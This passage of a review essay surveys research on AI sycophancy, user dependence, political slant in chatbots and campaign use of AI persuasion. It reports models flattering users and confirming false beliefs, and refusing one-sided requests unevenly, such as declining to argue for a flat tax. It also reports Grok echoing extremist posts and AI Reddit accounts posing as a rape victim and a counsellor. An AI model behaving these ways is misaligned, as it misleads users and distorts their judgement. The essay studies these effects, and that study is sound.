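Nobody has told the model to flatter in either case, but when approval counts for half of the score, training favours the flattering reply. People usually rate a reply as soon as they have read it, long before the candle business fails, so their ratings can't reflect the consequences of the advice.

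OpenAI believes something like this happened. Its early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, together weakened the main signal that had held sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The same preference for approval affected OpenAI's decision to release the update. The small share of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because of the trial results. It has since called this the wrong decision, added such tests, and committed to blocking a release over a model's behaviour even when user trials look good.

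### What agreeable advice does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models from several companies and found that sycophancy extended beyond GPT-4o. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models still sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

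The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of these conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. One version of the chatbot endorsed their actions about as often as commercial models do, and the other disapproved.

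After talking with the agreeable version, people rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. The effects were about 1.5 to 3 times as large in the imagined conflicts, where people had less at stake and knew less about the other side. In participants' messages to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement.

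People also trusted the agreeable model 6% to 9% more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. Some called it objective or fair when it had only repeated their own view. In one of the imagined-conflict experiments, telling people that an AI wrote the reply lowered their opinion of the reply but did not reduce its effect on their judgement.

Cheng and colleagues had no group that received neutral advice or no advice, so the gap between the two versions might come mostly from flattery making people more certain or mostly from criticism making them less certain. Nobody had established who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise.

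Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did include people who got no advice, and reached a more reassuring result. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. For each one, they first said which way they were leaning, then talked with an ordinary chatbot, talked with one instructed to be more sycophantic, or decided alone.

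The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning. Yet it moved people away from that leaning. The gap between the choices of people who had started on opposite sides shrank by 0.22 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82.3% of them had expected the gap to grow.

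The likely reason is that even a flattering reply contains useful information. Participants who talked with the ordinary chatbot were more accurate on questions with a right answer. For example, someone who is inclined to give a stranger nothing may hear that this is perfectly reasonable, but also that many people give something. The extra-sycophantic version removed most of the benefit, but it still didn't push people further apart than deciding alone did.

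The two studies differ in what the advice was about. People have little pride at stake in a portfolio exercise, but an argument with a sister involves their view of themselves. The chatbot can correct a mistake about probability from its training, whereas its only information about the sister comes from the user. Flattery is probably most harmful in disputes of this kind.

They also disagree about whether users reward flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Both results can be true if people like some validation but dislike a lot of it. In that case, the market would keep chatbots about as sycophantic as they are now. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 54 other models and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time.

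### Attachment, dependence and changed beliefs

A continuing relationship with a chatbot can affect people in three ways that are easy to confuse. Attachment is an emotional bond, and someone who is attached may be sad when a conversation ends. Dependence means that someone can't easily do without the chatbot, or keeps returning even though they get less and less out of it. The relationship can also change what someone believes, about the chatbot or anything else. Someone can be attached to a chatbot without depending on it, and can pick up a false belief from one they don't care about.

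Kirk and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, measured all three in a randomised trial. Their 2,028 participants talked with a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers first found the pattern of activity inside an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, that goes with seeking a relationship (joking, expressing feelings, claiming life experiences and showing interest in the user). They then added or subtracted this pattern to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British politics.

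After the first session, people rated warm versions 11 points more engaging than cold versions on a 100-point scale, but after the twentieth only 4 points more. People with a warm version also reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, a sign of attachment, and this difference grew slightly over the month. They felt better understood than people with a cold version, though that feeling declined.

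The researchers looked for dependence by identifying participants who grew sadder at parting from the model while liking it less. This pattern, which does not amount to a diagnosis of addiction, appeared in 23% of participants. However, sorting people by whether two ratings rose or fell creates four groups, and chance alone could put about a quarter of participants in each. Comparing the randomly assigned versions is more informative. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person showed the pattern. For personal conversations with a warm version, it was one more for every 11.

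The relationship also changed beliefs that nobody had set out to change. People who used a warm version moved 14 points towards seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool. They also became 5 points more inclined to believe that AI systems really are conscious, though most still thought they were not. A single conversation had no such effect on belief in AI consciousness a month later.

Users' attachment and wish for future companionship peaked at a level of warmth about halfway between the unmodified model and the warmest version. When Kirk and colleagues rated 100 commercial and open models on the same scale, the typical model from 2025 was a little below that level, and newer models were warmer than older ones. A company that made its chatbot slightly warmer would therefore probably increase attachment. If it judged the change by first impressions, it would also overestimate how much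 users would like the chatbot a month later.

Attachment also gives the company another kind of influence, because the company can alter or remove the companion. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* recounts that users described something like grief after Replika removed its erotic roleplay feature. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a qualitative study of Replika by Laestadius and colleagues with similar findings. A user who would lose a companion by leaving is in a weaker position to object to a higher price or a new policy than someone who uses a chatbot to fix spreadsheets.

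### Loneliness and who becomes a heavy user

Companion chatbots also help some people, at least for a while. Earlier experiments by De Freitas and colleagues found that talking with one reduced loneliness, mainly because users felt heard. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites this work along with evidence that structured mental health programmes using chatbots reduced anxiety, especially among lonelier people. But *Irresponsible Counselors* describes a study by Liu and colleagues that identified a group of "satisfied dependents" who were less lonely but scored higher on problematic use.

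Trials that ran for several weeks have found little lasting benefit or harm. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, warm versions improved people's mood right after a conversation but had no detectable effect on loneliness, anxiety, depression or general wellbeing after a month. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. But the people who discussed personal matters were no worse off than those who had talked with the AI only once, so they may have missed a benefit rather than suffered harm.

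A smaller trial assigned 183 people to chat with a companion chatbot or play word games every day for three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the two groups showed no overall difference in loneliness or relationships, and that the word games were more habit-forming. Both trials recruited ordinary volunteers, so they provide little evidence about people who are already isolated or ill.

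Results look worse in surveys of people who chose a companion for themselves. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. It reports that sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, through less contact with other people. But lonely people are more likely to seek out a companion, so the companionship may not be the cause.

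Suppose 200 of 1,000 people are lonely, and chatbots have no effect on anyone. Half of the lonely people become heavy users, but only a tenth of the other 800 do. Of the 180 heavy users, 100 are lonely, or 56%. Of the remaining 820 people, 100 are lonely, or 12%. In a survey, heavy users would be more than four times as likely to be lonely as everyone else, even though chatbots caused none of the loneliness. Surveying the same people twice helps, but someone whose marriage is failing may both withdraw from friends and turn to a chatbot between the surveys.

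Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning how long people went without AI. They paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and software blocked more than 30 services. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, whose members also met more people in person. In a survey two weeks after the break, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations, though only 442 people answered it.

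These people mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some said that during the break they asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have asked ChatGPT. An assistant may therefore reduce human contact even when users have no emotional bond with it, because asking it is easier than asking a person. The effect was small, and participants knew they were taking a break, which may have encouraged them to make plans with other people. Their mood and general wellbeing did not measurably improve.

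### Distorted judgement in real conversations

Experiments can't ethically encourage delusions or dependence, so evidence on the worst cases has to come from ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude during one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic at the time of the study. The team had Claude models classify the conversations, so that no one needed to read them, and looked for three ways in which a conversation could disempower a user:

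- The user could come to hold false beliefs, for example when Claude confirms that neighbours are spying on them.
- The user could hand over moral judgement, for example by asking Claude whether a partner is a bad person and accepting the verdict.
- The user could hand over personal decisions, for example by sending a break-up message that Claude wrote.

Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common of the three, found in 0.076% of conversations, or roughly 1,100 in the sample. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Milder cases were more common, and their frequency depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

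The researchers looked for actual harm as well as the potential for it. They found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief and acted on it in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of a regretted or inauthentic action in 0.018%. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted, and later wrote things like "it wasn't me." These rates may be too low, because people who regret following advice often don't come back to report it. They may also be too high. If the classifier wrongly flagged one in 2,000 harmless conversations, false alarms would account for about two thirds of a rate of 0.076%. The researchers warn against treating their figures as precise.

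Most often the user proposed an idea, Claude agreed emphatically, and the user built on the answer. Claude rarely invented the false beliefs itself. Both this pattern and users' ratings resemble the GPT-4o episode. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Ratings were below average only where users had acted against their own values or judgement, and these users often said they regretted it.

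Anthropic could therefore make the problem worse by training on these ratings alone. The researchers also tested a model that Anthropic trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers and uses to score replies during Claude's training. Selecting replies by its scores had little effect on how often they were disempowering.

In the rated conversations, disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear. New models may have contributed, but people may also have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or a larger share of the people leaving ratings may have had personal problems.

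Several American states sued OpenAI in 2026 over harms of this kind. They allege that the company falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI points to the protections it has built for younger users. The figures for Claude can't settle these allegations because they come from another company's chatbot and cover single conversations, while a delusion may develop over months.

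## Political slant in chatbots that were not told to persuade

Most people who bring politics to a chatbot want practical help. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) analysed real conversations and found that information seeking, writing and document processing made up 89.5% of users' political messages. These users haven't asked to be persuaded, and no campaign is paying to persuade them. The platform can still influence them if the model's answers favour one side, even if nobody at the company intended it.

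### Writing assistants with an opinion

In an early experiment, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 2023) asked 1,506 people in the US to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others used an editor in which GPT-3 suggested a continuation whenever they paused. Using hidden instructions, the researchers had the model argue that social media is either good or bad. Participants could accept a suggestion word by word or ignore it.

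People with an assistant were about twice as likely as people without one to argue for the view its suggestions supported. They did most of the writing themselves, accepting no suggestions in 63% of their sentences and a whole suggested sentence in only 11.5%. The effect was largest among people who finished quickly, but it also appeared among those who spent four to six minutes on the task. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone (*d* = 0.22). The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction (*d* = 0.19).

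Only 10% of participants found the assistant's suggestions unbalanced when the suggestions matched their own view, and 30% did when the suggestions contradicted it. These shares are approximate because participants reported their original views only at the end, after the assistant had already influenced some of them.

The influence probably did not come only from good arguments. Arguments should win people over gradually, but participants' texts leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people partly infer their opinions from what they have just written. If so, a writing assistant could change opinions without supplying the many facts that made chatbots persuasive in the British experiments.

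*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people in total, in which attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. This makes it less likely that the first result depended on its single topic, which the researchers had chosen because few people hold fixed views on it. Both teams built their assistants to be biased, so the experiments show what a platform could do but don't measure the effect of ordinary autocomplete.

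### The models' own leanings

Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Persuaders*, studied the political leanings that models already had. They had each of 18 models choose between Joe Biden and Donald Trump 100 times, and 16 of them chose Biden every time. When asked about the two men's policies on 45 subjects, the models refused 35.6% of requests to describe the negative effects of Biden's policies, but 16.9% of the same requests about Trump's.

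Post-training seems to strengthen the lean toward Biden. A version of the model Mixtral trained only on raw text chose Trump 53 times out of 100, while the version trained for conversation never did. But Alibaba's Qwen chose Biden every time even before post-training, so the lean must also come from the raw text.

The researchers then had 695 registered American voters discuss the candidates' policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo for five exchanges, and did not tell the models to persuade anyone. Another 240 people only wrote down their own thoughts. Everyone divided 100 points between the candidates before and after. Afterwards, those who had talked with a model gave Biden 1.5 to 2.3 points more than those who had only written, depending on the model.

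That is about as much as a chatbot achieved when told to persuade. The gap in Lin and colleagues' American experiment amounts to about 1.5 points per campaigning chatbot. The comparison is rough because the candidates and control groups differed, but an instruction to persuade may add little when the candidates are so well known.

The paper's headline figure is larger, with Biden's lead among participants growing from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. Participants who split their points equally were counted as undecided, so someone who moved from 50 to 51 points for Biden then counted as a Biden voter. About a quarter of the undecided participants moved to his side.

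Potter and colleagues could not establish that the models' slant caused the shift. GPT-4 leaned least towards Biden and had the largest estimated effect, though the differences between models could be due to chance. Some Trump supporters complained of an obvious slant and became more favourable to Trump. A milder slant may therefore work better on opponents.

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of slant by assigning it at random. They used hidden instructions to make GPT-3.5 liberal, conservative or neutral, and 299 Democrats and Republicans each used one version. In one task, participants learned about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. In about 81% of first questions, participants asked what the subject was. In the other task, they played a mayor dividing a budget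 among four services and discussed their plan with the chatbot. The table shows how much each service's share of the budget changed, in percentage points, when people talked with a chatbot with the opposite political leaning.

| | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, conservative chatbot | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans, liberal chatbot | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

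On the obscure subjects, people also tended to move towards the chatbot's side, including people from the other party. On liberal proposals, the liberal version shifted people's views no more than the neutral one did, apparently because the neutral version had also moved people in both parties in a liberal direction.

All three versions used much the same persuasion techniques in the budget task but covered different topics. The conservative version focused on citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal version on a fairer society and the most vulnerable residents. A fact-checker would find few problems with either.

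Just over half of the people with a slanted chatbot recognised the slant. Fisher and colleagues found no sign that recognising it protected them, though the groups were too small to rule out some protection. People who said they knew more than most about AI were swayed somewhat less in a few comparisons. Warning people in advance may work better. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a short notice that models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively, but the models in its two experiments were instructed to persuade.

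Other work has found the same kind of influence from unmodified models. In an experiment reported in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul and Ibrahim, 2025), voters who discussed a policy with a model moved 3.5 percentage points towards the position the researchers had measured in that model. People who followed the news or were used to chatbots moved just as much. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes a study in which even chatbots' answers to simple questions about history shifted readers' opinions. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports that this happened even when the answers were accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint by Yousefi and Madsen, on chatbots not prompted to persuade, as further evidence that everyday conversations can shift political views.

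### Compared with deliberation and with search

A shift in opinion is not in itself a sign of harm, because someone who learns that a policy costs less than they thought has a good reason to change their mind. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, propose judging a chatbot by whether it moves people in the same direction as informed public deliberation does, a standard people can accept without agreeing on which policies are right.

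Hewitt and colleagues compare chatbots with deliberative polls, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing material. The citizens then discuss the issues in small groups, question competing experts and take the same survey again. Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four such polls held in the US between 2019 and 2023. They had 4,088 Americans each talk with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three quarters of the participants discussed the proposals, and the rest, the control group, discussed travel.

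Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the chatbot conversations. The researchers found no such relationship in the control group. The six models had very similar effects, although participants rated GPT-5 as less accurate, compelling and enjoyable than most of the others.

The chatbots did not bring people's opinions closer together, however. In the deliberative polls, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 points on a 0 to 10 scale. After the chatbot conversations, the gap had not measurably changed, and the overall spread of opinions had grown slightly, though not clearly more than in the control group. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that sycophancy is the reason. A Republican in a deliberative poll has to listen to Democrats, while a chatbot may mostly build on what its user already thinks.

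The main result is encouraging, but the benchmark is easier to meet than it sounds. It compares only the views people end up with, so a chatbot could also do well by inventing statistics in favour of whatever informed citizens tend to support. About half of the proposals concerned how chatbots should behave, a subject on which a chatbot is hardly neutral. The benchmark may itself be slanted, because the organisers of deliberative polls choose the experts and the briefing material.

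In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had 1,147 British adults research two political subjects, such as immigration and climate change, using either a search engine or one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral). Participants rated true and false statements on a seven-point scale before and after their research. Both groups became better at telling true from false, and their improvements differed by an estimated 0.02 points (interval −0.09 to 0.13), which the researchers had decided in advance to treat as negligible. Chatbot users also finished 6% to 10% sooner.

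The experiment also gives a reason to doubt that chatbots cause every leftward shift seen after people talk to them. Participants agreed more with progressive statements after researching a subject, and the shift was just as large with a search engine as with a chatbot. The control group in *Hidden Persuaders* looked nothing up, so some of the movement towards Biden might have happened with any source of information about the candidates' policies.

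In a second experiment with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o to be persuasive or sycophantic and found no difference from the ordinary version. This result is less reassuring than it looks because the persuasive version argued for a randomly chosen side, so opposite effects may have cancelled out in the averages. The researchers also didn't test any model known for a strong political bias.

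### Grok on X

A platform can change a chatbot's slant overnight by editing its system prompt. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is the clearest example. People on X, the social network Musk also controls, tag Grok under a post to ask, for instance, whether a claim is true, and everyone who reads the thread sees the reply.

In February 2025, users discovered an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed the instruction and blamed an employee. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation, and the company started publishing Grok's prompts. In July, xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and within days Grok was praising Hitler. xAI deleted that instruction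 and apologised. It blamed a faulty update that had made Grok echo the posts it was answering, including extremist ones.

People noticed the second and third changes because the replies were so strange. If xAI had told Grok to prefer one side's sources on immigration, the replies would have looked normal, and most people who used the slanted writing assistant saw nothing wrong with it. Publishing the prompts makes such a change easier to spot, but doesn't reveal slant that comes from training.

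Without the instructions it gets on X, Grok looks much like its rivals. Grok 4 influenced people in much the same way as the other models when Hewitt and colleagues gave them all the same minimal prompt. Potter and colleagues had 11 models, including a version of Grok, vote in a simulated election between Kamala Harris and Trump, and the models as a group strongly favoured Harris.

Hackenburg and colleagues cite three 2026 studies of how people call on Grok in arguments on X, one of them about the 2025 election in Portugal. It would take an experiment to learn whether Grok's replies change the minds of the people reading the thread, who may number in the thousands.

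### How companies test for even-handedness

OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of political bias in late 2025. OpenAI tested its models with roughly 500 questions on 100 subjects, with wording that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A model scored the answers for five kinds of bias, such as expressing a political opinion or covering only one side. OpenAI reported about 30% less bias in GPT-5 than in earlier models, and estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 ChatGPT replies showed any sign of it.

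Anthropic gave models 1,350 pairs of requests that differed only in their political side, such as requests for an essay supporting a policy and an essay opposing it. A Claude model judged whether the two answers in each pair were equally thorough and helpful. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, GPT-5 in 89% and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%.

Anthropic tested whether a model serves both sides equally when each asks for help, which matters most for users who want something written. OpenAI's test is closer to what happens when someone just asks a question. Each company chose its own questions and used its own model for grading, although Anthropic published its test so that others could run it.

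Neither test measured how the answers affect readers, and the scores may not predict this well. GPT-5 did worse than Grok 4 on Anthropic's test, yet Hewitt and colleagues found no significant difference in how the two changed people's views. An overall score can also hide the partisan position a user gets when asking about only one subject. Aldahoul and Ibrahim compared 43 models with American legislators, judges and voters, and found that the models looked moderate only because strongly partisan positions on different subjects cancelled out.

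### The argument that persuasive AI concentrates power

Elections, lobbying and fundraising reward whoever persuades best. Since AI is now more persuasive in text than even expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues warn that access to the most powerful systems could decide such contests. A campaign that could afford the best model could then beat one with a stronger case or more talented advocates.

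A political slant that a developer builds into its model influences everyone who uses the model in the same direction. No opponent offsets it, whereas two campaigns that use equally persuasive chatbots largely cancel each other out, as rival advertisements do. Advertisers can already pay to steer a chatbot's users towards a product, but a developer could favour a policy without paying anyone.

Suppliers also decide which positions their models will help users argue for. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr prepared their disclosure experiment, GPT-5.6 Terra refused to argue for a flat income tax in five of ten trial runs and offered a comparison of tax systems instead. Even if the refusals were well meant, advocates of a flat tax would have had less help than their opponents. Governments also have an interest in these choices. Hewitt and colleagues mention a 2025 executive order against "woke AI"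 in the US federal government as one reason developers now have to take slant seriously.

The immediate effect on elections is probably small. In a survey by Luettgau and colleagues, 13% of eligible British voters said they had used a chatbot to find political information relevant to their vote in 2024. If every chatbot had the same slant and raised one party's vote share by one percentage point among the people who consulted it, that party would have gained 0.13 points nationally. If half of all voters consulted chatbots, it would gain half a point. A gain of that size would change the result of only a very close election, though a slant that lasted for years could have effects that no experiment has measured.

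### Cheap advocates, informed citizens and rival models

AI could also spread persuasive power more widely. A tenants' association can't pay professional canvassers £140 an hour, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, but it can use the same chatbot as its landlord. It could even use a somewhat smaller model and lose little persuasive effect, because ten times as much training compute added only about 1.6 points in the *Science* experiments. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* quotes the team behind those experiments as saying that training models to persuade could concentrate power in the companies that do it best, but could also give small actors a capability they never had.

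Reaching an audience is still expensive, and it accounted for nearly all of the cost per conversation that Chen and colleagues estimated. Cheap models therefore help small groups most when people already want to hear from them, or when the group needs to persuade only one person, such as a council official. They help less when a group has to pay to reach a million strangers and compete with a richer opponent.

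A second reply is that chatbots leave people better informed, and that informed people are harder to influence. The search experiment supports the first claim, at least for the ordinary models of 2024. The second claim is less certain, because following political news did not protect voters from influence in the experiments of Potter or of Aldahoul and Ibrahim.

Competition should limit a supplier's power if users who dislike a chatbot's politics can switch to another. But as with paid recommendations, users have to notice the slant first, and leading models seem to lean in similar ways, so switching may change little. Competition could also reward slant, since some participants in Potter and colleagues' experiment said they would enjoy talking with an AI that took a side. *AI Pandering* (2026) raises the possibility that chatbots tailor information to each user's beliefs, since their answers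 adapt to what the user said earlier. Potter and colleagues saw a mild form of this, as the models leaned further towards Biden when they talked with his supporters. If suppliers competed by tailoring answers in this way, each would have less power, but Democrats and Republicans could end up with different accounts of the same policy.

*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) proposes that a single service let users talk with several AI voices instead of one. A user who asked about a flat tax might hear one voice defend it and another object. This would make one-sided answers easier to notice, although the platform would still choose the voices.

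## Campaigns, covert operations and other uses outside the laboratory

Nearly everyone in the experiments so far had agreed to take part, and the researchers paid them to stay. Campaigns, governments and at least one research team have tried AI persuasion on people who had not consented. The evidence from these cases is much weaker, because campaigns rarely hold back a control group and many of the figures come from firms that sell the technology.

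### The Reddit experiment

On the Reddit debate forum r/changemyview, posters award a "delta" to comments that change their minds. For several months up to the spring of 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran accounts there that posted comments written by language models, without telling other users. The model received only the post it was answering in one version, while in another it also received the poster's likely age, gender and politics, which a second model had guessed from their earlier posts.

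The researchers reported in their draft that the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments did. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, places the AI accounts at the 98th percentile of real users. When OpenAI had contractors rate arguments written for the same kind of post, GPT-4o reached about the 78th percentile. Linch takes the gap as a sign that laboratory tests understate what models can do.

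The accounts used false identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Nobody on the forum had consented to the experiment, and the forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI comments. The researchers replied that asking for consent would have spoiled the test and that a person had checked every comment for harm. After the moderators complained publicly, the researchers dropped their plan to publish.

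Ethics aside, the figures are weak evidence. The researchers did not randomly assign posters to an AI or a human, so the comparison is with whoever commented, including people who quickly wrote one line. A delta shows only what a poster was willing to concede in public that day, on a forum that exists to reward changes of mind. The invented identities also make it hard to tell how much the model's arguments contributed, since a human who made up a relevant life story might have done well too. Without a published paper and data, outsiders can't check the analysis.

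Linch thinks the lying makes the result more realistic, because people who use AI for illegitimate persuasion will also lie. That is a fair point about the kind of persuasion the experiment tested, but it doesn't improve the measurement.

### Bots that text voters

American campaigns have been more open about their use of AI. Convos, a startup launched in 2025, wants to replace the usual campaign text, a "big block of information followed by a link", with a conversation (Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*). The campaign supplies its speeches, press releases and website, and the company says its bot discusses nothing else. According to a July 2026 NPR report, KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI*, a person almost always writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. Convos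 worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and roughly 50 more by the summer of 2026.

The table shows how many people talked with such bots in 2026, according to the senders' own counts. Vector Political is a Democratic firm that trains bots for campaigns, and Ace Parsi was a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia. Parsi's figures and Vector's later ones come from CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*.

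| Sender | Texts | Conversations or replies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend Our Courts (Wisconsin, April) | 1.1 million recipients | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Vector Political (by July) | 2.5 million | 20,000 to 30,000 | 0.8% to 1.2% |
| Vector Political (by autumn) | 3 million | 35,000 | 1.2% |
| Ace Parsi's campaign | 23,000 | 400 | 1.7% |

Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector, told NPR that a higher share of people respond, 5% to 10%. Both figures can be true if the firm texts each person several times, or if a request to stop counts as a response. He told CBS that 10% to 20% of those who reply stay for at least an hour, though an hour of texting can include long gaps and needn't mean an hour of attention. If the same share held for Parsi, his 23,000 texts led to 40 to 80 long conversations.

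An AI phone campaign did worse. In 2024 an AI caller from the company Civox phoned almost 1,000 voters in five minutes for Matthew Diemer, a candidate in Ohio, and nearly all of them hung up within seconds of hearing that it was an AI (DT Next's *The year of the A.I. election that wasn’t*).

Neither vendor has reported how many votes its conversations changed, and there are reasons to expect a smaller effect than in the experiments. Vector trains its bots in deep canvassing, which was less persuasive than a plain instruction to persuade in Hackenburg and colleagues' British experiments. Convos has its bots open with a sentence, an introduction and a question. That probably suits a phone screen, but a chatbot lost its lead over expert debaters when it had to write short messages slowly.

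Campaigns also use the bots to learn about voters. Convos scores each person from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (keen to work for the campaign), and Parsi's campaign received the scores and every transcript. Santalucia told CBS about a woman who, after more than half an hour with a bot, described coming to terms with her parents' racism, which she said she had never told anyone about. The bot had introduced itself as a digital assistant. Santalucia was reading the messages as the woman wrote them, which the woman may not have expected.

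This information can also give voters some influence over the candidate. Parsi used it to phone people the bot had ranked as strongly opposed to him. But the campaign alone decides how to use what voters tell the bot.

Competing firms have declined to sell the bots. Josh Justice, who runs the texting platform Peerly, told NPR that using generative AI to communicate with voters is unethical, although a disclaimer would make it "a lot better." Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, which works for progressives, worries about false information and voters provoking a bot into saying something horrific in the candidate's voice.

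### The Wisconsin Supreme Court election

The largest deployment in the table took place before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026. Defend Our Courts, an outside group supporting the liberal candidate Chris Taylor, used Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) quotes a message in which the bot introduced itself as a virtual assistant and offered to answer questions about Taylor's record.

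Taylor won by about 20 points, twice the liberal candidate's margin a year earlier (Pirlot, 2026, *Victory margins in Wisconsin Supreme Court elections in the past decade*). The bot can't have produced a win of that size. If a million people voted, a 20-point margin would be 200,000 votes. Even if all 10,000 people who replied had switched from her opponent to Taylor, her margin would have grown by only 20,000 votes.

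Many other groups were campaigning. America Votes, a progressive organisation, reports that its coalition of 18 groups knocked on more than 90,000 doors, made over 220,000 calls and sent over a million texts and 1.1 million pieces of mail.

The effect of a campaign method can be measured in such a race. Vote Forward, which has volunteers write letters to voters, tested two sets of letters before Wisconsin's 2023 court election. Its *Wisconsin Supreme Court 2023* reports that one set raised turnout by 0.6 percentage points, while the other's effect of 0.1 points was too small to interpret.

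Defend Our Courts could have run a similar test by withholding texts from a random 100,000 of its 1.1 million voters and comparing turnout afterwards. With about half of each group voting, the margin of error would be roughly a third of a percentage point. But if only 1% of people reply and the bot raises their turnout by 10 points, which would be a remarkable success, turnout among everyone texted rises by only 0.1 points. Even an experiment this large would probably miss that effect. Because ballots are secret, it also couldn't measure how people voted, only whether they did.

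### AI advertisements in the midterms

Campaigns spent far more on advertisements made with AI than on bots. Tadepalli reports that they spent at least $187 million on these advertisements for the 2026 midterms, with about 90% coming from Republicans, who lost badly. He also reports that the campaigns acknowledged the advertisements were not very effective.

Tadepalli argues that if AI messages had changed minds, the side that sent most of them should have beaten its polls through a late swing. The polls instead underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is reasonable evidence against a large late effect, but it can't rule out a small one, because polls miss for many reasons and a four-point error could easily hide a one-point effect. It also can't rule out persuasion in September, because the October polls would already have reflected it.

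The advertisements are also a poor test of what the experiments measured. A video with computer-generated crowds, like any other video, can't respond to a viewer's objection. The money went to airtime for a format that already had small effects, and AI mainly made the footage cheaper to produce.

### Covert operations

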